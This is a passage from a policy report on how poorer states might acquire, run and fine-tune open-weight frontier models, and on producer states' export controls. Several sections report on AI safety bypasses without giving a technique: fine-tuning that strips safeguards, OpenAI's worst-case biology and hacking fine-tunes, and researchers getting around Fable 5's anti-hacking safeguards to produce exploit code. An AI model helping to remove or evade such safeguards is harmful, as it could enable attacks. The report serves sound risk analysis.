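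Smuggling has supplied chips on a large scale, mostly to China. CNAS researchers estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 5,000 chips, or under 4 per cent of the middle estimate for 2024. Prosecutors don't catch all smuggling, however, and the estimate is very uncertain.

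These figures are little help in estimating how many chips reach poorer states, but they show how few such a state would need by comparison. One copy of K3 runs on sixteen chips, about 1/9,000 of the number that may have entered China in 2024. Controls that make it hard for a Chinese company to collect 50,000 chips could have almost no effect on purchases this small.

Chinese accelerators are another possibility. The vLLM project's October instructions link to a version of K3 for Huawei's Ascend chips, but the chips are scarce. A US Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to companies in China. The official had reasons to give a low figure, which Huawei had reasons to dispute, but Z.ai's reported delays in late 2026 suggest that Chinese developers still don't have enough chips. Beijing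 could still spare sixteen for a friendly government with almost no effect on China's own supply.

A state can also get some of the benefit of advanced chips without having any. NDTV Profit's *How Nvidia Chips Ended Up Helping A Satellite Iran Used To Watch*, which relays a CNBC investigation, reports that the Chinese company Chang Guang used sixteen Nvidia A800s to train a model for analysing satellite images. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had acquired a satellite from the company's network in September 2024 and later used it to watch American bases. The headline implies a closer link between the chips and the surveillance than the account supports. Chang Guang's scientists described the model in July 2025, after the sale, and nothing in the account shows that anyone used it on Iran's images. It is also unclear when the company bought the chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to commercial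 customers in China for parts of 2022 and 2023. The case shows that Iran could buy a finished service from a Chinese supplier, not that it has the chips or can run a large model.

### The hard case of North Korea

The best public evidence on North Korean hardware comes from AI papers that the country's scientists published in international journals between 2023 and 2026. The Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a South Korean research institute, examined these papers, and the fullest available account of its study is *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡* (羅, 2026). Researchers at Kim Il Sung University, the State Academy of Sciences and other institutions had used Nvidia's Tesla P100, a server chip; Nvidia's GeForce RTX 2070, a gaming card; and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 820, a phone processor. All three came out between 2016 and 2018.

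K3 would be a very poor fit for this equipment. A P100 has 16 gigabytes of memory, so by the simple rule it would take 88 of them to hold K3 at 4 bits, and 98 to hold the actual file. The RTX 2070 has 8 gigabytes, so it would take twice as many. 98 P100s draw about 25 kilowatts, so electricity would not be an obstacle. Software would be a serious obstacle. When K3 came out, vLLM supported it on Nvidia's two most recent generations of chips and one recent AMD chip, so North Korean programmers would have to write much of the code for the P100 themselves. They would then have to divide the model among thirteen servers that might be connected by a slow network.

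Running a smaller model is more plausible. At 4 bits per weight, K2-Horizon's 375 billion weights would fit on twelve P100s. Sixteen, which is two ordinary servers, would leave some working memory. INSS concludes that the papers show North Korea has at least laboratory-grade servers and consumer cards, but not that it has built any large AI infrastructure. A laboratory with such servers could perhaps run a model of this size slowly, if its engineers solved the same software problem.

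The institute doesn't know how the chips got there. It thinks they may have come from second-hand markets or through third countries, and an earlier INSS report suggested a network centred on China with shipping and finance in Southeast Asia. The Human Rights Foundation's newsletter, *AI for Individual Rights*, states as fact that second-hand chips were smuggled into the country, which the institute only suspects.

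The papers probably understate North Korea's hardware. They cover tasks such as speech synthesis and face recognition, for which a P100 is good enough, so the researchers didn't need the best chip in the country. According to MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025), North Korean researchers have designed programs for low-power settings with little data since the late 1990s. Scientists who publish abroad also have a reason to leave out recently smuggled equipment, and the military units most likely to get the best chips don't publish at all.

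Two H200 servers would be easy to hide. They fit in a small room and use less electricity than a modest factory, so satellites wouldn't spot them. The servers and their equipment would cost about $1 million at the prices assumed above, under a thousandth of what the FBI says North Korea stole from Bybit. *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략* (윤, 2025) lists energy, hardware and the shortage of data in a closed network among the structural limits on North Korean AI. The energy shortage would matter for a 3.6-megawatt installation with thousands of agents, but hardly for a two-server installation drawing 28 kilowatts.

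The hardware may also be outside the country. 24tv.ua's *Хакери Північної Кореї автоматизували свої атаки за допомогою ШІ*, citing Reuters, reports that the South Korean security firm Genians found programs for running AI models on servers used by Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group. The programs included Ollama and GPT4All, which people mostly use to run small models on ordinary computers. The article doesn't identify the models the group ran, the chips or the country. *North Korea shows off 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* (Morales, 2026) describes a chatbot that North Korea showed off in November 2026. That chatbot could likewise run on a few old graphics cards or on a rented server in China.

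There is public evidence that North Korea has old chips in its laboratories and that its hackers have set up software to run models on their own servers. There is no public evidence that it has sixteen modern chips in one place or has ever run a model as large as K3. Sixteen chips would be affordable and easy to conceal, so the lack of evidence should only slightly lower the estimated likelihood that North Korea has such a setup. It is much stronger evidence against an installation with thousands of chips, which would need megawatts of power, a long series of shipments and dozens of engineers, and would give foreign intelligence services many more chances to notice it.

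## What fine-tuning can add and what it costs

A downloaded model may write stilted Nepali, misread the abbreviations in army reports or decline to discuss weapons. Fine-tuning can correct faults like these at a price most governments could afford. It is much less likely to improve a recent model's reasoning, because the developer has usually done most of the training for reasoning already.

### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

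In full fine-tuning, engineers collect pairs of questions and good answers, and training software compares the model's predictions with each answer. The software then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Full fine-tuning takes several times as much memory as the model itself, because the software also stores the latest correction for each weight and running averages of earlier ones. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that it took 1.2 terabytes of memory for GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights.

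That paper introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Much of a language model consists of large matrices, each of which turns a list of numbers *x* into a new list *Wx*. LoRA leaves *W* fixed and learns a small correction, the product of two thin matrices *B* and *A*. The output becomes

*h* = *Wx* + *BAx*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *k*, where the rank *r* is a small number that the engineers choose. They therefore train *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *d* × *k*. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix at rank 16, the two methods compare as follows:

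- Full fine-tuning: 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 numbers
- LoRA: 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 numbers, or about 0.4 per cent

*B* starts as all zeros, so the model behaves as before until training begins. At rank 16, the correction can shift the matrix's output in only 16 independent directions, which is often enough to redirect abilities the model already has. In tests on GPT-3, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be sufficient. With DeBERTa, which has 1.5 billion weights, they trained 4.7 million numbers, and the model averaged 91.3 on a set of English comprehension tests, against 91.1 for full fine-tuning. These tests are weak evidence that the method would work as well on harder jobs, such as teaching a model a language it barely knows.

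The correction is also small enough that a government could store many different ones. For GPT-3, a correction could take up 35 megabytes, while a fully fine-tuned copy of the model takes up 350 gigabytes. A government could keep one large model in memory and switch between a correction for the courts and another for the tax office.

### Why the largest models remain difficult

LoRA saves memory because the software stores corrections and averages only for the small matrices. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) puts this memory at three times the number of weights in *A* and *B*. But the whole base model still has to be in memory, because every training example passes through it. LoRA cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, which is the size of GPT-3 itself.

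Full fine-tuning of GPT-3 took 1.2 terabytes of memory, or about 7 bytes per weight. At that ratio, Kimi K3 would need about 19 terabytes, the memory of 137 H200s. LoRA needs far less, but training still takes more memory than answering questions. If a ministry's two H200 servers can only just run K3, they might be too small to fine-tune it. Even if they were large enough, staff could not use the model during training.

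*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that misuse of the largest open-weight models is mainly a risk from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes so much computing power and expertise. Z.ai co-wrote the framework and benefits from this conclusion because it publishes such models, but the memory figures support the conclusion.

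A smaller model avoids most of the problem. One with 32 billion weights needs 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which leaves more than half of a single H200's memory free for LoRA training. A poor state may therefore have to choose between using a very large model mostly as published and adapting a smaller one thoroughly.

### Language, format and willingness to answer

Fine-tuning works best when the base model already has most of the necessary knowledge and the examples only have to show how to use it. A few thousand well-chosen examples can teach a model to write in a ministry's house style, fill in a standard form or expand military abbreviations. Chinese military researchers tried something similar with ChatBIT, an intelligence tool based on a Llama model. Fine-tuning can also help a model work in languages that large developers neglect, as Tse and colleagues point out, although the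 model needs some grounding in the language first.

The Swiss canton of Ticino made a model of this kind by fine-tuning Apertus, a below-frontier model that Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that it translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout, but gives no scores. Scout is also a modest point of comparison, since Meta released it in April 2025. Still, the case is encouraging for small governments, because Ticino has only about 350,000 people and the documents are ones an official may not want to send to a foreign provider. However, Switzerland has plenty of money and specialists, and the canton could build on a national model that Ghana or Nepal would have to import.

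Fine-tuning also changes which questions a model will answer. Anyone who holds open weights can remove the model's safeguards, so a developer's rules can't stop a government from using its own copy for military work.

### K2 Think and the limits of better reasoning

The strongest evidence that fine-tuning can improve reasoning comes from the United Arab Emirates. In September 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think. It built the model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, a downloadable Chinese model with no special training in reasoning. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

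The team first trained Qwen on worked solutions that another group had collected from a reasoning model. This raised its score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, to 79.3 per cent, with most of the gain in the first third of the training. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and the software reinforces successful attempts. This second stage used nearly 92,000 problems but improved the AIME result by only about 5 per cent. Reinforcement learning on the original Qwen model improved the result by nearly 40 per cent, although the final score was lower than with both stages.

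K2 Think's training on worked solutions seems to have added mathematical ability, rather than merely helping the model find answers it could already have reached with enough attempts, as one sceptical view holds. Cheng and colleagues compared the original model with the version trained on worked solutions, using AIME 2024 questions. After about 128 attempts at each question, the trained version had solved 93.3 per cent of them, while the original was still well below that. But much of the added ability came from another model's solutions, so K2 Think is also an example of distillation.

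The finished K2 Think system averaged 68.0 per cent across four sets of competition problems, just ahead of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b at 67.2 and behind GPT-5 at 80.2. Unlike the other models, K2 Think had help from a separate model that wrote a plan for each problem and another that picked the best of three answers. Without this help, its average falls to 63.6 per cent, behind gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.1. The help is a legitimate way to get more from a small model, but fine-tuning alone didn't bring K2 Think level with the larger ones.

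Two thirds of the questions in that average come from one set of older olympiad problems, some of which may have been in Qwen's original training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues warn in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that such contamination makes results unreliable. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen2.5 only excels at math thanks to memorized training data* reports that the gains of Qwen2.5 models on older tests came mainly from memorised questions, and that the same training methods failed on newly written ones. K2 Think's 81.2 per cent on AIME 2025 is more convincing because that competition took place after Alibaba released Qwen2.5, but gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.1 both scored higher on it.

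The improvement was also uneven across subjects. K2 Think's average mathematics score nearly matched that of OpenAI's o3, which was then five months old. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, K2 Think scored 10 per cent and o3 scored 22 per cent. An intelligence service that needs broad knowledge would have been much better off with o3.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

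Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with strong engineers, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's training tools, they fine-tuned one version for biology and one for hacking, and compared both with o3.

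The biology version improved on many tests, mostly because it refused fewer questions and used web search. It still scored below o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and it led on that one by a single point. It also remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that.

The hacking version barely improved after training on 264 practice challenges. Its gain on harder, professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. On simulated networks, neither version completed an attack without hints. Other ways of drawing out more ability added at most four percentage points. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools or abandoning promising approaches, and more hacking practice did not fix these problems.

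OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that neither version reached OpenAI's "High" risk level. OpenAI wanted to publish the model, so it had an interest in that conclusion. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their data were limited and their tools simple, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a similar test of a 2026 model. Current open-weight models are much better at hacking even before fine-tuning, so the low absolute scores are out of date, though the finding that the gain was small will probably stay relevant for longer.

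Both studies suggest that fine-tuning adds less to a model when its developer has already done more of it. Reinforcement learning helped the original Qwen model a great deal but K2 Think's partly trained version of it only a little, and gpt-oss-120b had already been through extensive reinforcement learning before OpenAI's researchers started. The strongest downloadable models of 2026 have also been through extensive reinforcement learning. Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 with additional training alone, so large gains are still possible, but Z.ai is a frontier developer with far more chips and experienced staff than a less-resourced state has.

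### Giving the model documents to search

Fine-tuning is the wrong tool for many government tasks. An unmodified model can answer questions about a country's laws if a search program supplies the relevant passages. A ministry first divides its documents into short passages and indexes them. When an official asks a question, the program finds the closest matches and adds them to the question. The model then writes an answer based on those passages and can cite the source.

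Search is better than fine-tuning for facts that change. If parliament amends a law, the ministry replaces one file, whereas a fine-tuned model may keep repeating the old text until somebody retrains it. To comply with secrecy rules, the ministry can also limit search to documents the official has permission to read. A model fine-tuned on secret files may reveal their contents to anyone who uses it.

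Fine-tuning helps more than looking things up when a model lacks a skill or habit. Giving a model Nepali court records won't help if it can't read Nepali well. OpenAI's experiment showed a similar difference. Web search contributed a lot to the biology results, but in the hacking challenges the model didn't try to search 74 per cent of the time, and what it found helped only 4 per cent of the time.

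The two methods also work well together. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) reports that further training raised the score of the university's newer model on reasoning over long documents from 33 to 53 per cent. The model's hallucination rate (roughly, how often it gives a wrong answer when it should admit that it doesn't know) fell from 89 to 52 per cent. That is a big improvement, but an official would still have to check the answers.

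A government should usually try document search before fine-tuning, since search takes days or weeks to set up and shows where the model falls short. Fine-tuning can then target those weaknesses, for example by correcting the model's Nepali or training it to flag when the documents don't contain an answer.

### Scarce data and scarce testers

Even OpenAI struggled to find good training data. Its hacking dataset contained no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws, and Wallace and colleagues judged that assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice would have. Finding good data is harder for a poor state. In an intelligence service, for example, only the analysts whose work the model is supposed to speed up can write good example answers about intercepted messages.

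Classified data also rules out rented foreign chips, so the government has to train on its own machines, with engineers who have security clearance.

Testing the result is just as important, because fine-tuning can make a model worse. Cheng and colleagues tried limiting the length of K2 Think's answers early in reinforcement learning and raising the limit later, as other teams had done. The model ended up weaker than it was before reinforcement learning, and longer training didn't repair it. They found the problem by testing the model repeatedly. Tse and colleagues warn that even harmless training examples can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, which matters to a ministry that wants to keep them.

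To see whether training has helped, the team has to keep some examples out of the training data and test the model on them before and after. If a model scores 80 per cent on a 300-question test, the margin of error is about 4.5 points, so a gain of three points might be chance. If the answers are paragraphs, specialists have to grade them. MBZUAI could draw on a large university team for K2 Think, whose paper has 31 authors. Papua New Guinea's Department of ICT would struggle to find a third as many people with similar skills.

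### Starting again with each new base model

A LoRA correction is made for the matrix it was trained with. A new base model has different weights and often matrices of a different size, so engineers have to train a new correction. They can reuse the examples and test questions, which makes these the most valuable things a fine-tuning project produces.

K2 Think lost its advantage in about three months. In December 2025, MBZUAI released its own new base model, K2-V2, which nearly matched the original K2 Think before the K2 Think team had worked on it. The university then repeated the training on the new base and released K2 Think V2 in January 2026, with a gain of four points on Artificial Analysis's index. K2 Think V2 has 70 billion weights instead of 32 billion, so it needs over twice as much memory at the same precision.

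A less-resourced state would probably fall behind in the same way, and would be slower to notice and respond. If it spends six months fine-tuning a model that is already four months behind the frontier, the result will be ten months behind when officials start using it, assuming the training adds nothing to the model's general ability. It would stop being frontier-class two months later. For hacking or cyber defence, the state might therefore do better to skip fine-tuning and switch to each new model as it comes out.

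### What a national model costs

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a fine-tuned national model costs single-digit millions of dollars, but they do not itemise the budget. The sums below are for a modest project in a country with fairly low salaries. They use Hyperstack's price for the chips and assumed figures for everything else. Thirty-two H100s have enough memory for LoRA training on a model the size of GLM-5.2.

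| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 20,000 examples, 45 minutes each to write and check, at $15 an hour | $225,000 |
| Engineers | Five for a year at $50,000 each | $250,000 |
| Rented chips | Ten two-week runs on 32 H100s at $80 an hour | $269,000 |
| Testing | Ten specialists for three months at $30,000 a year | $75,000 |
| **Total** | | **$819,000** |

This is a little under Woodward and Rogoyski's range. A project with secret data would have to buy its own chips instead of renting them. Two H200 servers and their equipment would cost about $1 million, bringing the total to roughly $1.6 million. OpenAI's assumed attacker would spend at least $1 million on computing alone. An ambitious project could therefore easily cost several million dollars.

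National projects' disclosed budgets are a rougher check, because they seldom separate fine-tuning from other work. The smallest model projects in the CNAS index have $250,000 in public funding, at most a quarter of the lower end of Woodward and Rogoyski's range. That would cover the examples in the table and almost nothing else, so these projects presumably rely on a university or company for staff and chips, or use a much smaller model. The estimate looks about right for a serious national model but too high for a narrow tool.

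A government would get far less for the same money by training a model from scratch. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that single-digit millions in 2026 could reproduce a model that cost tens of millions to train in 2023, but that model would be about three years out of date. They also estimate that testing and skilled staff cost much more than fine-tuning, so a government that can find $1 million for a national model may still be unable to pay the staff needed to keep it useful.

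## Whether producer states can withdraw access

A ministry that has paid for chips, engineers and training examples can still lose access to its model if the supplier's government intervenes. How much access it loses depends on whether it rents the model or holds the weights. The United States has written controls for both cases since January 2025, but only the control on rented models has caused anyone to lose access.

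### The 2025 framework and its exemption

On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. One aim, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was to reduce the risks from "unchecked proliferation of the most advanced AI models". The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, extended its chip controls worldwide. It also required, for the first time, a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Officials would refuse applications by default, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

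The rule left eighteen close allies almost unrestricted and barred states under a US arms embargo. Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025) lists North Korea, Iran, Afghanistan, Haiti, South Sudan and Zimbabwe among the barred states. Ghana, Nepal and Papua New Guinea were in a middle group that faced limits on chip imports. Those limits would hardly have stopped them from running a model such as Kimi K3, which runs on sixteen chips, because an exception for small orders let each buyer import roughly 1,700 advanced chips a year.

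The framework exempted all published weights. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best published one, even if its training had passed the threshold, since there is little point in withholding a model from a buyer who can download a better one. A new closed model above the threshold would therefore have needed a licence only until a published model overtook it. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by four months in early 2026, and at that lag the licence requirement would last about four months. Better open-weight models would have shortened the list of controlled models, even if developers trained more models above the threshold. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, likewise concludes that the rule covered only a narrow class of models.

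The framework was never properly tested. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The bureau promised a replacement, but Woodward and Rogoyski report that none followed. The underlying export-control law stayed in force, and a year later the government used it in a way few lawyers had expected.

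### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for cyber defence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

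The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in the Straits Times, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering the company to apply for a licence before supplying either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company's other models stayed available.

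*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, says Lutnick's stated worry was about military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that much weaker models could find them too. It said every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If the company's own account is right, the order withheld very little that a foreign intelligence service couldn't get elsewhere.

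Other explanations for the shutdown circulated. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had never raised this. The company had also quarrelled with the administration earlier in the year, when it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If any of these explanations is right, a foreign customer could not have predicted the shutdown from its own conduct.

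The controls had a new legal basis, and Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department, calls them "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the letter relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule against diversion to military intelligence. Both suit a product that crosses a border, but when a model is hosted, only the questions and answers cross it. Export lawyers doubted that this counts as an export, and Hoefer asks whether the controlled item is the weights, the act of answering or the capability. Anthropic complied, and the government lifted the controls before anyone had settled these questions.

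The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but left the requirement for Fable 5 in place. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that run critical infrastructure. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was back worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). But Mythos 5 stayed restricted, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners.

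Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, warnings about serious misuse and computing power for testing. OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at Washington's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Developers then had good reason to consult the government before selling their strongest models abroad, even if they had received no letter.

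### What customers lost and what they kept

Customers lost access to a rented model within hours, without notice and usually without a right to compensation. The US government published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. The order was aimed only at foreigners, but it also cut off Americans because the provider couldn't tell them apart. A provider that checks nationality in advance could obey a narrower order next time. Such orders would then disrupt fewer Americans, which would perhaps make Washington more likely to issue them.

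The practical damage was smaller than the headlines implied. Customers lost Anthropic's newest model, Fable, for about two and a half weeks, but those who kept their accounts could still use Opus 4.8, a model from earlier in 2026 that meets this report's definition of frontier-class. A ministry that used Fable to draft letters could switch models quickly, while a security team that had built its work around Fable's abilities had a harder time. Some businesses had to stop in the middle of tasks.

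The order had no effect on weights that people had already downloaded. A government with its own copy of GLM-5.2 or a Llama model could run it on 13 June as it had on 12 June. This is why CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* argues that the shutdown made open-weight models more attractive, and the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will turn to Chinese suppliers.

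The loudest reactions came from Europe. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a nation dependent on others for AI could be disconnected overnight, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that researchers disagreed about how Europe should respond. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build and run its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe couldn't compete with Mythos or Fable and should secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats.

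Neither remedy is much use to Ghana or Nepal. They can't train a competitor to Fable, and restricting trade with the United States would hurt them far more than it would hurt the United States. Downloading weights is the only protection against losing access that they can easily afford, so the dispute over whether developers may keep publishing weights matters more to them than the June order did.

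### The dispute over open weights

The argument intensified around the release of Kimi K3. On 24 July, three days before its weights came out, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an industry letter that had 25 signatories. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* names Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mistral among them. The signatories asked the US government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". Many of them profit from open models. Nvidia, for instance, sells chips to run them.

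US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could sanction Chinese laboratories that publish frontier models, SiliconANGLE reports. The US government had been complaining since April that foreign developers were distilling American models. Sanctions would punish the developer and might deter American companies from hosting or using its models.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with open ones, denied ever seeking a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted export controls on powerful chips, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for every sufficiently powerful model, open or closed. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* similarly argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or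 not they publish the weights, though it concedes that closed models were behind some of the most disturbing incidents.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading and that the United States should concentrate on regulating its use at home.

The two camps disagree less about ordinary models than their rhetoric suggests, but they do disagree about what should happen when a very capable open-weight model fails a safety test. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay that favours rules for each party according to what it controls, accepts that a government might stop a developer from publishing such a model, but only rarely. Even a strict American test would have limited reach, because the US government can't make a Chinese company take it. It can restrict what Americans host, sell and use, but an engineer in Accra could still download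 the weights from a Chinese website.

Beijing could stop Chinese firms from publishing their models. Compliance Week argues that China would need to add only a short list of requirements to its 2023 rules on generative AI to control who receives a finished model and whether the weights may leave the country. That argument concerns what is legally possible and is little evidence of what Beijing wants. Chinese firms have gained foreign users by publishing their models, which gives the government a reason to let them continue.

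By early December 2026, neither the US nor China appears to have decided whether to restrict access to Chinese open-weight models. The US doesn't seem to have banned them or carried out Bessent's threat. It had instead targeted the developers' supply of chips by tightening rules on Asian data centres that rent them to Chinese firms. China doesn't seem to have ordered its firms to stop publishing weights, since Raschka's comparison of 3 December still listed Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model.

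### Stopping new releases and recalling old ones

A government can stop a company from releasing a new model with a single order, but nobody can recall the copies once people have downloaded them. Those copies multiply quickly. Özcan and colleagues found that by July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were general-purpose models less than a year old.

The likely effects of different measures on a less-resourced state are as follows.

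| Measure by a producer state | Model the state rents | Weights it already holds | Future open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to a provider to close accounts | Lost within hours | No effect | No effect |
| Ban on publishing weights | No direct effect | No effect | None from that country's firms |
| Sanctions on a developer | Paying for it may become impossible | Still usable, but contractors may refuse to help | Fewer hosts and possibly fewer releases |
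| Refusal to sell chips | No direct effect | Usable until the servers fail | Harder to run if they need more memory |

A ban on publishing AI models would need both the United States and China to enforce it for years. COCOM, the committee through which Western governments coordinated limits on technology sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, is only a partial precedent because its members were allies, while the United States and China, the two main suppliers of AI models, are rivals.

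The supply of model weights could also end without any government order. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns that nobody should count on commercial companies to keep releasing them. A developer can stop if it wants to charge for its best model or no longer needs the publicity.

### Access by partnership

A state can also try to make itself worth supplying. The United Arab Emirates has done this on the largest scale. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 in April 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment and sell its Chinese investments. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates promised to align their security rules more closely with American ones, to prevent the diversion of American technology, and to finance data centres of at least equal size in the United States.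 That November the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to G42, subject to security and reporting requirements.

The Emirates got more chips than most countries can buy, but Washington kept its influence over them. Chips wear out and become outdated, so the buyer will need another approval in a few years. The partnership also gave no protection against the June order, which applied worldwide. Poor states have less to offer in return. Ghana can't finance an American data centre, although it could promise to exclude Chinese equipment or offer diplomatic support.

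China also offers partnerships. Kazakhstan developed AlemLLM, a language model that works in Kazakh, with support from the Beijing company 01.AI. Such partnerships provide skilled staff, which downloading a model does not. If the partnership ended, Kazakhstan could keep running any weights it holds, unlike a model it accesses through a rented account, but it would have to find someone else to build the next version.

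Commercial changes could end such support as easily as a political dispute. In early 2025, 01.AI stopped training the largest models and began helping customers use existing ones. Kazakhstan also depends on several countries, since the national supercomputer it opened in 2025 runs on Nvidia chips. No single supplier can cut off all its access, but either the United States or China could delay its next upgrade.

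### How fast a stored model loses value

If both countries stopped publishing weights, a model four months behind the best would stay frontier-class for another eight months. After that, how much its users lost would depend on what they used it for.

Hacking is probably where a stored model falls behind fastest. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model of eighteen months earlier. If the improvement was steady, a stored model's score relative to the newest model's halved about every seven months (18 × log 2 ÷ log 6 ≈ 7). The figure comes from a single test on which the earlier models made almost no progress, so stored models probably fall behind more slowly at useful work.

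A stored model could still break into the same networks as before, as long as nobody had fixed the weaknesses it relied on. Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI-run attacks so far have mostly exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, and many organisations leave these in place for years. An attacker who picks neglected targets could therefore keep using an old model for a long time. A defender has less choice, because it has to withstand whatever model the attacker uses. If Nepal's banks face attackers with current closed models, a two-year-old copy of K3 may miss the flaws that the attackers find.

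A stored model would lose value slowly for translation, summaries and document search, and the servers might fail before it stopped being useful. By then, programmers may have stopped adapting their software to run an old model on new hardware. A ministry that expects a long interruption would benefit from storing spare parts and a working copy of the serving software along with the weights.

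## How many governments have built or adapted their own models

Governments that worry about losing their supplier can train their own model or adapt a published one. The fullest public count of such efforts is the Sovereign AI Index from CNAS, whose data run to June 2026. It lists 184 projects in 67 countries, about 63 of which involve a model. Very few seem to have started from a frontier-class base. Among the 25 that disclose their base model, no base was clearly frontier-class when the national model came out, two came close, and 18 can't be judged because only the model family is public.

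### What gets a project into the index

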